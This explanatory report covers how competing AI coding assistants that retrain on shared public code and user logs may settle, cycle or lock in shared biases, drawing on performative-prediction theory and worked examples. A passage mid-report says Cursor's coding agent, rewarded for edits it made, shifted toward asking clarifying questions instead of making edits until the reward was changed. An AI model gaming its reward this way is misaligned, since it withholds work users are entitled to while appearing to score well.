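# Competing AI assistants that retrain on the same public text and code

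## How rival assistants come to learn from each other's output

AI writing and coding assistants include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Their vendors keep replacing the underlying models and train the new ones partly on public material, such as open code repositories, documentation, question-and-answer sites and other web pages. People now write some of that material with an assistant, so each vendor may collect text and code that its rivals' models produced.

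Researchers study such loops as performative prediction, a term for any case where a deployed model changes the data its makers later use to evaluate and retrain it. With several vendors, the problem becomes a game, because each vendor's data depend on what all of them have deployed. Researchers do not yet know whether such retraining settles down, cycles, or magnifies errors the assistants share.

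### One suggestion, from the editor to the training set

When a programmer begins a function, for example one that downloads a file, the editor sends the code around the cursor to the assistant, and the model predicts what comes next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the completion model at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, runs at every user action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Many predictions never reach the screen. In a simplified version of Cursor's training rule, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance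 is at least 25%.

A programmer who accepts a function from an assistant may rename a variable, delete a line and keep the rest. Vendors track how much of the accepted code users keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model led users to accept and keep 20% more characters. Editing removes the mistakes that the programmer notices but leaves those that look plausible, along with harmless patterns in naming, layout and choice of library.

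Then the programmer publishes the project in a public repository, and several vendors collect it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), public datasets that include source code, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered up to about May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and open-source software that Anthropic's crawler collected up to July 2026. GitHub trained its completion model on public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published descriptions of earlier language models and found that those models also shared a few common sources, especially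 Common Crawl and Wikipedia.

These documents show that vendors draw on the same sources, but not how much assistant-written code remains after filtering and removal of duplicates before training. The European Union's AI Act requires the summaries, but compliance is incomplete, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

### Three routes of influence

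The shared corpus is one of three ways a vendor's model can affect a rival's, and it can do so without anyone intending it. In Vu and colleagues' model of this process, vendors pool newly published output and train on all of it in the same way, regardless of whose system produced it.

Assistants also learn from each other's output through their vendors' private logs of which suggestions users accept. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026) that from April 24 it would train on individual Copilot users' interactions unless they opted out. GitHub says the data include suggestions that users accepted or modified and the code surrounding the cursor. It may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft but does not give them to outside model providers. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic trains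 on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it.

These logs are private, but a rival's output can still affect them. A programmer might have Claude write most of a file and later edit it with Copilot. Most of the code around the cursor is then Claude's, and the programmer is probably more likely to accept a Copilot suggestion that fits Claude's style than one that clashes with it. Copilot's next model learns from that acceptance. The logs also include code that isn't in the shared corpus. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest", but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while a user works on it, unless the user opts out.

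The logs can also affect a model much sooner than code in a public repository, which must first be crawled and then used to train a new model. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its completion model and gather the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks.

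Finally, a vendor can deliberately train on a rival's outputs, choosing the source and the amount. This is usually called distillation. There is little public evidence of it. OpenAI discloses that it used "specialized internal and third-party models" to generate some training data for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't name them, and there is no evidence that they were competitors' assistants. Distillation raises questions of contract and copying that have little to do with feedback through public data. This report focuses on the shared corpus and covers the acceptance logs only where they change the result.

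### Performative prediction with a single vendor

Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out the basic theory in 2020 for one model and one population that reacts to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. One of its examples is a navigation app that predicts a side road is fastest. Drivers take the road, and it fills up.

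An invented example from code completion illustrates the definitions. Two libraries, A and B, download files equally well. Programmers write 60% of new download calls unaided and choose A for two thirds of these. For the other 40%, they accept the assistant's suggestion. The assistant's model is a single number, θ, which is its estimate of the probability that the next call uses A. The assistant suggests A with probability θ, so A's share of new download calls is 0.4 + 0.4θ.

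That formula is the distribution map, the rule for what data will appear once a given model is in use. Its general notation is D(θ).

Sensitivity bounds how far the data move when the model changes. In the example, raising θ by 10 percentage points raises A's share by 4 points, so the sensitivity is 0.4. In general, a map D has sensitivity ε if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two sets of data is usually the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

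In repeated retraining, the vendor fits each new model to the data that the current one produced. If the vendor starts from an old corpus split evenly between the libraries (θ = 0.5), new code has A in 60% of calls. A model fitted to that code raises the share to 64%, the next raises it to 65.6%, and the share approaches two thirds with further retraining.

The process stops at two thirds. When the vendor deploys θ = 2/3, A's share of the new code is also 2/3, so the model already in use is the best fit to that code. Such a model is called performatively stable.

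A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself bring about. Let the error be the average squared difference between θ and what appears in the code, counting A as 1 and B as 0. The stable model has an error of 0.222. A model that always proposes A drives A's share up to 80% and has an error of only 0.200. It fits the resulting code poorly, since θ = 0.8 would have an error of 0.160 on that code, and ordinary retraining would immediately move away from it. It still scores best because it makes programmers more predictable. "Optimal" here means only the best score on the vendor's own measure, not that A is the better library.

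Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it is easier to check whether a model is stable than whether it is optimal. A vendor can confirm stability just by retraining on the data the model produced and checking whether the model changes, but to confirm optimality it would have to know how the world would respond to every other model it might have released. This is one reason so much of the theory concerns stable models, although retraining is sure to reach one only if the sensitivity is low enough and the error measure is well behaved.

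In the basic distribution map, the corpus depends only on the current model, but real repositories also keep old code. A variant called stateful performative prediction accounts for this by treating the new corpus as a mixture of the old corpus and the current model's effect. If 80% of the corpus in the download example carries over each round, the first retraining moves A's share from 50% to 52% instead of 60%. The share still ends at two thirds, but it takes far longer to get there. Based on the Llama, GPT and Phi model families, Vu and colleagues judge that vendors reuse old data and add new material from the web.

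Another simplification is that people react to a model's exact parameters, whereas programmers see only its suggestions. The largest gap is in measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by releasing a range of models into the real world and observing the data each one induced. The value of 0.4 above is made up, and no measured value for code assistants is available to replace it.

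Some changes in the corpus have nothing to do with assistants, such as those that follow a new version of a programming language. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts that a model causes from shifts that come from outside. An observer who sees only the corpus can easily mistake one kind for the other.

### One common distribution, or several linked ones

Kehrenberg and colleagues sort settings with several deployers (their word for those who put models into use) by how the data connect them. In one setting, all the models affect a single distribution. In another, each deployer has its own distribution, but every model affects every distribution. There is also work on deployers who want to agree on one common model but have fully isolated populations, a setting that fits neither the corpus nor the logs.

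Assistants that retrain on the shared corpus all learn from one common distribution. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this setting with competing map applications, which each forecast travel times, jointly influence traffic, and observe the same roads. Acceptance logs give each assistant a separate distribution that is linked to those of its rivals. The paper's example of this second setting is ride-hailing, where demand for one platform depends on its rivals' prices as well as its own because passengers compare prices.

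The assumption that vendors train on a common distribution describes the raw corpus better than it describes their training sets. In the download example, if two vendors fitted their models to exactly the same new code, the models would be identical after one round, however different they were before. Real vendors filter the corpus differently and add private data, so even by this route their training sets differ. The common distribution is best treated as a limiting case that vendors approach as public data make up more of their training sets.

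### Settling, cycling, and settling in the wrong place

Over successive rounds of retraining, the vendors' models may approach a performatively stable equilibrium, in which each vendor's model is the best fit to the data that all the models jointly produce. Further retraining then leaves the models unchanged.

The list may also never settle, and instead repeat a few states or wander irregularly. If programmers avoid whatever the assistants recommend, perhaps because a library that every assistant proposes attracts attackers, A's share of new code could become 1 − θ. A model at 0.3 then leads to code at 0.7, the model fitted to that code leads back to code at 0.3, and the cycle repeats forever. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of feedback self-negating and give a medical example in which a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to return, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient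 stays well.

The remaining possibility is that the models settle on something biased. Bias has to be judged against a standard from outside the loop, such as what programmers would choose unaided or whether the code is secure. If the assistant in the original download example proposes A 15 percentage points more often than its training data warrant, say because the people who rated its answers during training liked A, then A's share of new code becomes 0.46 + 0.4θ. Retraining converges just as fast as before, but A's share ends at 76.7% instead of two thirds. The extra ten points matter a good deal if A is a coding habit with a security hole.

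So a loop can settle and be biased at the same time, and a proof that retraining converges is no assurance about where it ends. Worse, the vendor's usual accuracy check would miss the problem. At the end point the model estimates A's share at 76.7%, the code contains 76.7%, and the fit is perfect. Several vendors do not help if they all have the same quirk. Such a shared bias survives averaging over vendors, whereas quirks that point in different directions would partly cancel. (A loop that cycles can be biased as well, if it circles round a tilted average.)

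Narang and colleagues warn in general terms that retraining without regard to its effect on the data can reinforce bias. Cursor found a related problem in its own logs. Its coding agent was rewarded partly for the edits it made and could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so training moved it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the company had not noticed and changed the reward. This is only a partial parallel, because the fault lay in the reward within one vendor's system. Cursor could catch it because it tracked the editing rate separately and controlled the whole loop, whereas no single vendor controls the shared corpus.

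### Two meanings of competition

Papers on this subject use "competing learners" in two senses. In the weaker sense, several vendors are present, but each fits its next model to the data it finds and ignores its own influence on that data. If this repeated retraining settles, it reaches a performatively stable equilibrium. In the stronger sense, vendors plan against each other, and each considers how its own model will change the data, given what its rivals have deployed. The result, if they settle, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of models from which no vendor gains by changing its own, counting the effect of the change on the data. Some authors call the two equilibria ex-ante and ex-post performative stability.

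Narang and colleagues distinguish performatively stable equilibria from Nash equilibria by splitting the effect of a small change in a vendor's model into two parts. The first is the change in how well the model fits the current data, and the second is the change in error caused by the data shifting in response. At a performatively stable equilibrium, the first part is zero for every vendor, whatever the value of the second. At a Nash equilibrium, the two parts cancel.

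In the download example without the quirk, two vendors that each supply half of the assistant-written calls both end at θ = 0.667 if they simply retrain, and at 0.75 if they both plan. When both plan, A's share of new code is 0.70, so each vendor proposes A somewhat more often than the corpus warrants, because the gain in predictability makes up for the poorer fit. A single vendor supplying the whole 40% would end at θ = 1.

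To plan, a vendor must also know much more than it needs for simple retraining. Narang and colleagues assume that every player knows the others' parameters, arguing that deployed decisions are in effect public. That is reasonable for a university's published admission rules but much less so for commercial models whose weights are secret. A planning vendor would also need a fair idea of how programmers respond to models it has never released. Simple retraining requires neither kind of knowledge, and it is the more natural first description of vendors that collect the same public code.

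## When repeated retraining settles

Simple retraining settles if a change in the deployed models leads, through its effect on the data, to a smaller change in the next models. Narang and colleagues formalized and proved this for any number of competing learners. Later work sharpened the condition, and an older result on parallel computing extends it to vendors that retrain at different times. The main theorems rely on an assumption that does not hold for neural networks.

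### The game and its contraction constant

In the game, n vendors each choose a model. Vendor i's model is a list of parameters, θᵢ, and θ is all n models together. Once the vendors deploy their models, vendor i draws its data from a distribution Dᵢ(θ), which depends on every vendor's model. Vendor i's loss is its model's error on one piece of data.

A vendor's loss could also depend directly on a rival's model. Narang and colleagues call the game separable if it does not, and they expect most practical cases to be separable. Training an assistant to predict the next piece of public code is one such case, because the error depends only on the assistant's own model and the code. The loss would depend directly on rivals' models if the assistant were instead trained to win users away from them.

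Three quantities decide whether repeated retraining is sure to settle:

- α is the least rate at which the average loss curves upward as a model moves away from the best fit. A loss with α above zero is strongly convex, which means that it has one lowest point and rises from there at least as fast as a parabola.
- γᵢ is the sensitivity of vendor i's data, or how far the distribution can move when the whole list of models moves by one unit.
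- βᵢ limits how much the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the model's parameters) can change when a piece of data changes by one unit.

The contraction constant combines them:

K = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + (β₂γ₂/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²]

If K is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the models' distance from it by at most K. With K = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If K is 1 or more, a stable equilibrium may not exist.

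The proof compares the results when vendors retrain from two different lists of models, θ and θ′. Vendor i's data in the two cases differ by at most γᵢ times the distance between the lists, so the gradients of its average loss differ by at most βᵢγᵢ times that distance. The model that best fits the first data set has a gradient of zero on that data, so its gradient on the second data set is small. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least α, a small gradient means the best fit to the second data set is close by, within βᵢγᵢ/α times the original distance. Combining these bounds across vendors as in Pythagoras's theorem gives K. Retraining therefore brings any two lists closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink every distance, repeated retraining leads to the same list of models from any starting point.

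A vendor may also release a new model after a little training rather than fully fitting it, as Cursor does with its completion model. Narang and colleagues prove that vendors taking one gradient step per round converge, but with the step size they chose, K must be below about 0.29. With smaller steps, K below 1 is enough, even if each vendor sees only a random sample of the data. The expected squared distance then shrinks to a floor set by the sampling noise.

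### What the constants mean for an assistant

The theorem uses a single α for every direction in which a model can change, and takes it from the direction where the loss is flattest. Code in a rare programming language makes up little of the corpus, so the average loss barely changes with the parameters that matter only for that language. A modest change in the data could therefore move the best values of those parameters a long way. As a result, K may be large even if retraining is stable for common languages.

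The limit on β rules out losses whose training signal would change drastically after a slight edit to one file. The limit is easy to check for numbers, but for code someone must first decide what counts as a slight edit, since deleting one character can break a program.

The limit on γ requires the corpus to respond smoothly to new models, but thresholds can make it jump. Because of Cursor's 25% acceptance threshold, a tiny change in the model can make a suggestion appear or vanish. Over millions of programmers such jumps probably average out, because different suggestions cross the threshold at different times. But a vendor that blocked one library would still change the corpus abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a jump measured in Wisconsin public schools. Schools often assign extra help to students whose predicted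 chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the students' actual chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cutoff.

### Two vendors that copy the corpus

An invented example shows how K works and where it is too conservative. The style measure is the number of comment lines per 100 lines of code, and people writing unaided average h = 20. Vendor 1's assistant writes a share c₁ of the new corpus and vendor 2's writes c₂. Each vendor retrains its assistant to write at exactly the new corpus average. If the two assistants currently deviate from h by d₁ and d₂, the new corpus average deviates from h by c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, and so do both assistants after retraining.

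Suppose the assistants' shares are 0.3 and 0.2, and they start at 30 and 15 comment lines, which are deviations of +10 and −5 from 20. The new corpus averages 22. Both vendors fit that average, so the next corpus averages 21, and the one after that averages 20.5. The common deviation is 2, then 1, then 0.5, and it keeps halving. If the loss is half the squared difference, α and β are both 1 and K = √[2(c₁² + c₂²)], which is 0.51 here, so the theorem applies.

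With shares of 0.8 and 0.1, K is 1.14, so the theorem does not guarantee that the models settle, but they still do. If vendor 1 starts at +10 and vendor 2 at 0, their common deviation goes from 8 to 7.2 to 6.48, shrinking by a tenth each round.

The problem is that K uses Euclidean distance, which can grow even when the largest deviation falls. At the start, the large vendor deviates from the equilibrium by 10 and the small vendor by 0, so the pair is at a distance of 10. After one round, the small vendor has picked up some of the large vendor's deviation and both deviate by 8, which puts the pair at a distance of √128, or about 11.3.

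### The reflexivity matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, track the influence between each pair of vendors. They consider vendors that learn from a common distribution, where each vendor's loss depends only on its own model. For each pair, aᵢⱼ limits how much vendor i's gradient can change when vendor j's model moves by one unit, and μᵢ is the curvature of vendor i's loss. Each entry of the reflexivity matrix Γ, Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ, is the furthest that a unit change in vendor j's deployed model can move vendor i's next model.

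If d lists each vendor's distance from equilibrium, then after one round of retraining each distance is at most the corresponding entry of Γd. After t rounds, the bound is Γᵗd, which goes to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of Γ is below 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that in this case there is a single performatively stable equilibrium and retraining approaches it geometrically. With only one vendor, the condition becomes the one from the single-vendor theory.

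In the copying example, both rows of Γ are (c₁, c₂) because both vendors fit the same average. The eigenvalues are c₁ + c₂ and 0, so the spectral radius is the total assistant-written share. For shares of 0.8 and 0.1 it is 0.9, so the new condition guarantees convergence where the condition based on K did not.

With squared-error losses and data that respond linearly to the models, K is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Γ. K is never smaller than the spectral radius and can be much larger. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a ring in which each learner responds only to its neighbor, with strength c. The spectral radius is c for a ring of any length, while K is c times the square root of the number of learners. With four learners and c = 0.6, the spectral radius is 0.6 and K is 1.2.

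The table shows both measures for the copying example. The last column gives the number of rounds after the first needed to reduce the common deviation to a tenth or less.

| Shares of the new corpus | K | Spectral radius | Rounds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor with 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Two vendors with 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ten vendors with 0.05 each | 0.50 | 0.5 | 4 |
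| Two vendors with 0.45 each | 0.90 | 0.9 | 22 |
| Two vendors with 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.9 | 22 |

When vendors purely copy the corpus, the speed of convergence depends on the total share that assistants write, not on the number of vendors. If assistants write half the corpus, the half that people write has the same influence whether the assistant text comes from one vendor or ten. K equals the total assistant-written share when vendors are the same size and exceeds it when they are not, so K is least reliable for a market with one dominant assistant.

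Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of players in a more general game. They give each player a fixed total sensitivity and divide it among the players who influence its data. If all players are alike and have equal influence, the condition doesn't depend on the number of players and is the same as for a single learner. Their condition is also conservative when influence is unequal. For the copying example with shares of 0.8 and 0.1, it gives a constant of 1.2.

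The spectral radius describes long-run behavior, so deviations can grow before they shrink. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated 100 learners in a fixed order, with each responding only to itself and the learners after it. The spectral radius was only 0.5, but the average distance from equilibrium rose at first because disturbances accumulated along this one-way chain. Something similar could happen if small vendors learn heavily from the output of large ones but have little influence on them.

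Real retraining also misses the best fit, because data are finite and training is imperfect. If each round multiplies the largest deviation by r < 1 and then adds an error of at most e, the deviations end up no larger than e/(1 − r). In the copying example, an error of one comment line per round can leave the assistants 2 lines from h when the total share is 0.5, and 10 lines away when it is 0.9. The worst case occurs when all vendors share a bias and err in the same direction every round.

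### Above the threshold

Pure copying can't push the spectral radius above 1, because the assistants' shares of the corpus can't add up to more than 1. Exceeding 1 requires some amplification. For instance, if assistants exaggerated every deviation from the human average by a quarter, a total share of 0.9 would give a spectral radius of 1.125, and the deviations would grow.

Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a family of games with a spectral radius of 1 + ε in which no learning method does well at first, including methods more careful than plain retraining. The world is in one of two hidden states, each with its own equilibrium. The two equilibria are far apart, at a distance proportional to 1/ε, and the observations are so noisy that each round reveals very little about the true state. A learner that leans towards the wrong equilibrium incurs a minimum loss in every round. Until enough evidence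 builds up, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method the learners use and even if they pool their observations.

This bound holds for about 1/(2ε) rounds, which is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 and only 5 at 1.1. After that, the theorem gives no bound, and the learners may well have worked out the true state. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that no general guarantee can extend above 1, but particular systems above 1 may be easy to learn. If a vendor managed to measure a spectral radius of 1.05, the guarantee of stability would no longer apply, but the vendor would not have evidence that the system was unstable.

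### Vendors that retrain at different times

Both stability theorems assume that all vendors retrain at the same time. In practice, vendors release models on their own schedules and train on code that people wrote with older versions of rival assistants.

Whether repeated retraining settles or diverges can depend on when each vendor retrains. Suppose vendor 1's next deviation is 0.6 times its current one plus 0.6 times vendor 2's. Vendor 2's next deviation is 0.6 times its current one minus 0.6 times vendor 1's, because its users react against vendor 1's style. If both vendors retrain together, the deviations shrink by about 15% a round. But if vendor 1 retrains many times while vendor 2 doesn't retrain, vendor 1's deviation ends up at 1.5 times vendor 2's. If vendor 2 then retrains many times while vendor 1 doesn't, vendor 2's deviation ends up at −1.5 times vendor 1's. Each full cycle multiplies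 the size of the deviations by 2.25, so they grow without limit.

*Convergence Rate and Termination of Asynchronous Iterative Algorithms* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1989) gives a condition that rules this out. It studies processors that each update one part of a joint calculation at their own pace, using possibly outdated values for the other parts. The calculation converges on any such schedule if updating all the parts at once always shrinks the distance to the solution in a weighted maximum norm. This norm divides each part's deviation by a fixed positive weight and takes the largest result.

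Mahrous and Di Pietro use the same norm in their proof. When the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, the theory of nonnegative matrices guarantees that each vendor can be assigned a weight so that every round of retraining shrinks the largest weighted deviation. They analyze only simultaneous retraining, but the 1989 result applies directly to their map and also covers staggered retraining.

The copying example with shares of 0.8 and 0.1 shows why. Suppose both assistants are within 10 comment lines of the human average. The first vendor to retrain fits a corpus within 9 lines of that average, so its new model is within 9 lines too, while the other vendor's model is still within 10. Once both have retrained and the older models' code has left the training data, both models and all the remaining code are within 9 lines. After the next such round they are within 8.1, and the bound keeps shrinking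 in this way. The order of the releases doesn't matter. A corpus can also blend the output of several past versions, because an average of values within 10 lines is itself within 10 lines.

The reflexivity matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction. In the example where one vendor's users react against the other's style, every entry is therefore 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2, so the condition fails even though simultaneous retraining would settle. Leaving out direction makes the condition stricter, which is why its guarantee holds regardless of when each vendor retrains.

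Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also require that no processor stops updating and that outdated values eventually drop out of use. A discontinued assistant that people keep using breaks the first requirement. If vendor 2 in the example with shares of 0.3 and 0.2 never moved from −5, vendor 1 would still settle, but at 18.6 comment lines instead of 20. Old code in public repositories makes the second requirement harder to meet. The models still reach the same end point, but more slowly, as in the download example, because each piece of old code makes up less and less of the corpus.

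Delay alone slows convergence without preventing it. Rivals' output reaches a vendor more slowly than its own logs do. Suppose two vendors each learn from their own output and from the other's, with a weight of 0.25 on each. Without delay, the deviation halves each round. If the rival's output arrives three rounds late, the formula in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gives a factor of about 0.78 per round instead of 0.5. Such delays slow convergence less when the vendors influence each other less.

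### Neural networks break the convexity assumption

The neural networks behind current assistants do not satisfy strong convexity. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives a different list of parameters but the same predictions. The best fit is therefore not unique, but the proofs above require it to be.

In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) prove convergence for a single learner by placing assumptions on its predictions rather than its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even where it isn't in the parameters. They also assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions, which suits assistants. Under these conditions, retraining converges to stable predictions if the network can represent any average of two functions that it can represent individually. Real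 networks generally lack this property, so for them the theorem guarantees only that retraining ends in a small neighborhood of a stable model.

In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues place a stricter limit on how the data may respond to a change in the model. They measure the response by the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences in probability. This divergence is infinite if one model leads to data that could never appear under another, as when a new assistant introduces a function name that no earlier version could have produced.

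Using older data can help retraining settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, a 2024 paper on a single learner, shows that retraining is proven to settle under feedback about 15% stronger when each model is fitted to the last two rounds of data instead of one. With more than five rounds, the proof covers a narrower range of feedback strengths than it does with one, but this is a limit of the proof and not evidence that a longer memory causes instability.

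Neither improvement removes a basic difficulty. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) points out that the neural-network theorem requires the learner to find the exact minimum of a non-convex loss in every round, which ordinary training can't guarantee. The paper instead analyzes gradient training with a weaker goal, a model whose average gradient is zero on the data it produces. Such a model may not be the best fit to those data.

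These results all concern one learner, and Mahrous and Di Pietro leave the case of several learners under weaker curvature assumptions to future work. The copying example depends less on such assumptions than the general theorems do, because it doesn't require the parameters to converge, only that each retrained assistant reproduces the corpus average for the style in question. Whether real assistants do this has to be measured.

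### When the distribution map is unknown

A vendor cannot calculate K without knowing the distribution map, even if its loss is convex. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace β and γ with one quantity that vendors can estimate during retraining. After each round, a vendor calculates the gradient of its new model's loss on the old data and on the new data, then divides the difference between the two gradients by how far all the models moved. Its estimated sensitivity is the largest ratio so far. Retraining converges if α exceeds the square root of the sum of the vendors' squared true sensitivities. With finite samples, α must be more than twice that root, and convergence is then highly probable but not certain.

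If α is too small, the method raises it by adding a penalty on large parameters to each vendor's loss. Zhong and colleagues tested this in simulations. In the simulation closest to competing assistants, two platforms made predictions that shifted both the inputs and the outcomes. The method settled within 5 rounds with a combined error of 0.027, while plain retraining had errors between 0.10 and 0.12. In a simulated ride-hailing market based on Uber and Lyft data from Boston, the method's advantage over plain retraining grew as the feedback got stronger.

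"Arbitrary" in the title means that the distribution map may have any unknown form, as long as its sensitivity is finite. Sudden jumps in the data therefore remain a problem, and the method still needs strong convexity or its equivalent for games. The vendors also settle at an equilibrium of the penalized game, not the original one. To set the penalty, each vendor must know the sensitivities of all the others, and competitors are unlikely to share them.

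The estimate can be misleading. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that the entries in their matrix describe how one learner's gradient would respond if another had deployed something different, and that an outside event may affect both learners at once. If a new version of Python changes the corpus in a month when the vendors barely change their models, the ratio in Zhong and colleagues' method becomes very large, even though the assistants caused little of the change.

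Farina and Perdomo need no conditions on the distribution map because they prove stability for a mixture of models rather than a single model. The mixture is equivalent to a vendor keeping all its past versions and giving each user one at random. It becomes stable however the data respond, provided the vendor trains by a no-regret method, one whose average loss over time comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Under suitable conditions on the loss, gradient descent is such a method, and so is retraining if each model is fitted to all the data so far rather than just the latest round. The result extends to several vendors. For squared error, the remaining gap from stability shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

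One of their examples has no single stable model. The model is a number θ, and the data are always 0 if θ is above one half and always 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data makes the model jump between 0 and 1 forever. But an even mixture of one model just above one half and one just below is almost perfectly stable, because it produces equal numbers of zeros and ones, and no fixed prediction does noticeably better on that data. Vendors normally give users the newest version rather than a random draw from all past ones, so the releases users get can keep swinging even when the mixture is stable.

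## When repeated retraining cycles, and what damps it

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model that jumps between 0 and 1 forever. The equivalent in the download example would be every programmer picking library B when the assistant favors A, and A when it favors B. If the assistant starts by favoring A, a vendor that retrains only on the latest code finds only B, releases a model that proposes B, and then finds only A. Each new model fits its training data perfectly but is completely wrong about the code written after its release.

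The data in this example change abruptly when the model crosses one half, but retraining can also cycle without such a jump. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the data equal ε times the model, and the loss is the model multiplied by the data. If the model is 1, the data are positive, so the loss is lowest at −1. The data then become negative, and the best fit is 1 again. This happens for any ε above zero, however weak the feedback, because the loss has no curvature and the best fit is therefore at one end of the range or the other. Strong convexity prevents this, but retraining can still cycle if the feedback is strong enough.

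### Many vendors and an outcome that moves against them

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several vendors that predict the same outcome from the same features. One of their illustrations is a market in which hedge funds forecast prices and move them by trading on the forecasts. In their model,

outcome = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · features + noise

Here θ₀ is the effect of the features when nobody makes predictions, and θᵢ is vendor i's model. The positive number λᵢ measures how strongly that model pushes the outcome the other way. The collective influence L is the sum of the λᵢ. If every vendor raises its weight on a feature by 0.01, the feature's real effect falls by 0.01 × L.

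Each model is a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Vendors update the weights by exponentiated gradient. In each round, a vendor computes the slope of its average squared error with respect to each weight, multiplies that weight by e^(−η × slope), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η sets the step size. This update is more cautious than fitting a new model to the latest data.

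Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given L, the models converge to the performatively stable equilibrium if the learning rates are small enough. The result holds for any number of features, and vendors can have different learning rates as long as the ratio between them stays bounded. It also requires that every initial weight is above zero and that the game avoids certain borderline cases. The proof approximates small steps by a smooth path along which one quantity keeps falling until the models reach the equilibrium. In this model the equilibrium also has the lowest total error, so vendors lose accuracy if their models fail to settle.

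The other theorem fixes the learning rate and lets L grow. With two features and the same rate for all vendors, the updates become chaotic, in the sense defined by Li and Yorke, once L is large enough. In this kind of chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together, yet keep separating by more than some fixed distance. Cycles of every length also exist. The definition doesn't specify how common such starting points are, and in some maps that are chaotic in this sense, almost every starting point leads to an ordinary cycle.

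L can be large because a few vendors have a lot of influence or because many have a little. Piliouras and Yu conclude that adding vendors eventually causes chaos at any fixed learning rate, but this assumes each newcomer adds its own influence. A new coding assistant that mostly takes users from existing ones would leave L about the same.

### Where the simulated case becomes unstable

Piliouras and Yu also simulate a case with two features, in which a single number, the weight p on one feature, describes the model. The stable point is p = 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−(1 + L)(p − 0.7)). At L = 14, both p and the prediction error vary chaotically. From their starting value of p = 0.2, the formula gives 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472 in the next five rounds. The behavior remains erratic when the vendor estimates the gradient from a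 small sample.

The theorem doesn't say how large L must be, but a calculation from the formula gives the point at which the equilibrium in this case loses its stability. Near 0.7, each round multiplies a small deviation by

1 − (1 + L) × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1 − 0.21(1 + L)

Deviations shrink only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires L below about 8.5. At L = 9, just past that limit, the model settles into a cycle between about 0.83 and 0.57. At L = 14 the factor is −2.15, so each correction overshoots by 2.15 times the original error.

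A smaller learning rate raises the limit on L. At L = 14, a learning rate below about 0.032 would make the equilibrium locally stable again. If vendors instead fitted a completely new model to the latest data in every round, each round would multiply the deviation from equilibrium by −L, and the models would keep swinging for any L of 1 or more.

The chaos proof assumes that all vendors start from the same model and therefore change identically. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems because, in the simulated case, vendors that start from different models become more alike even while their log-odds swing together. The formula for several vendors implies that the gap between any two vendors' log-odds shrinks in every round, because they all learn from the same data.

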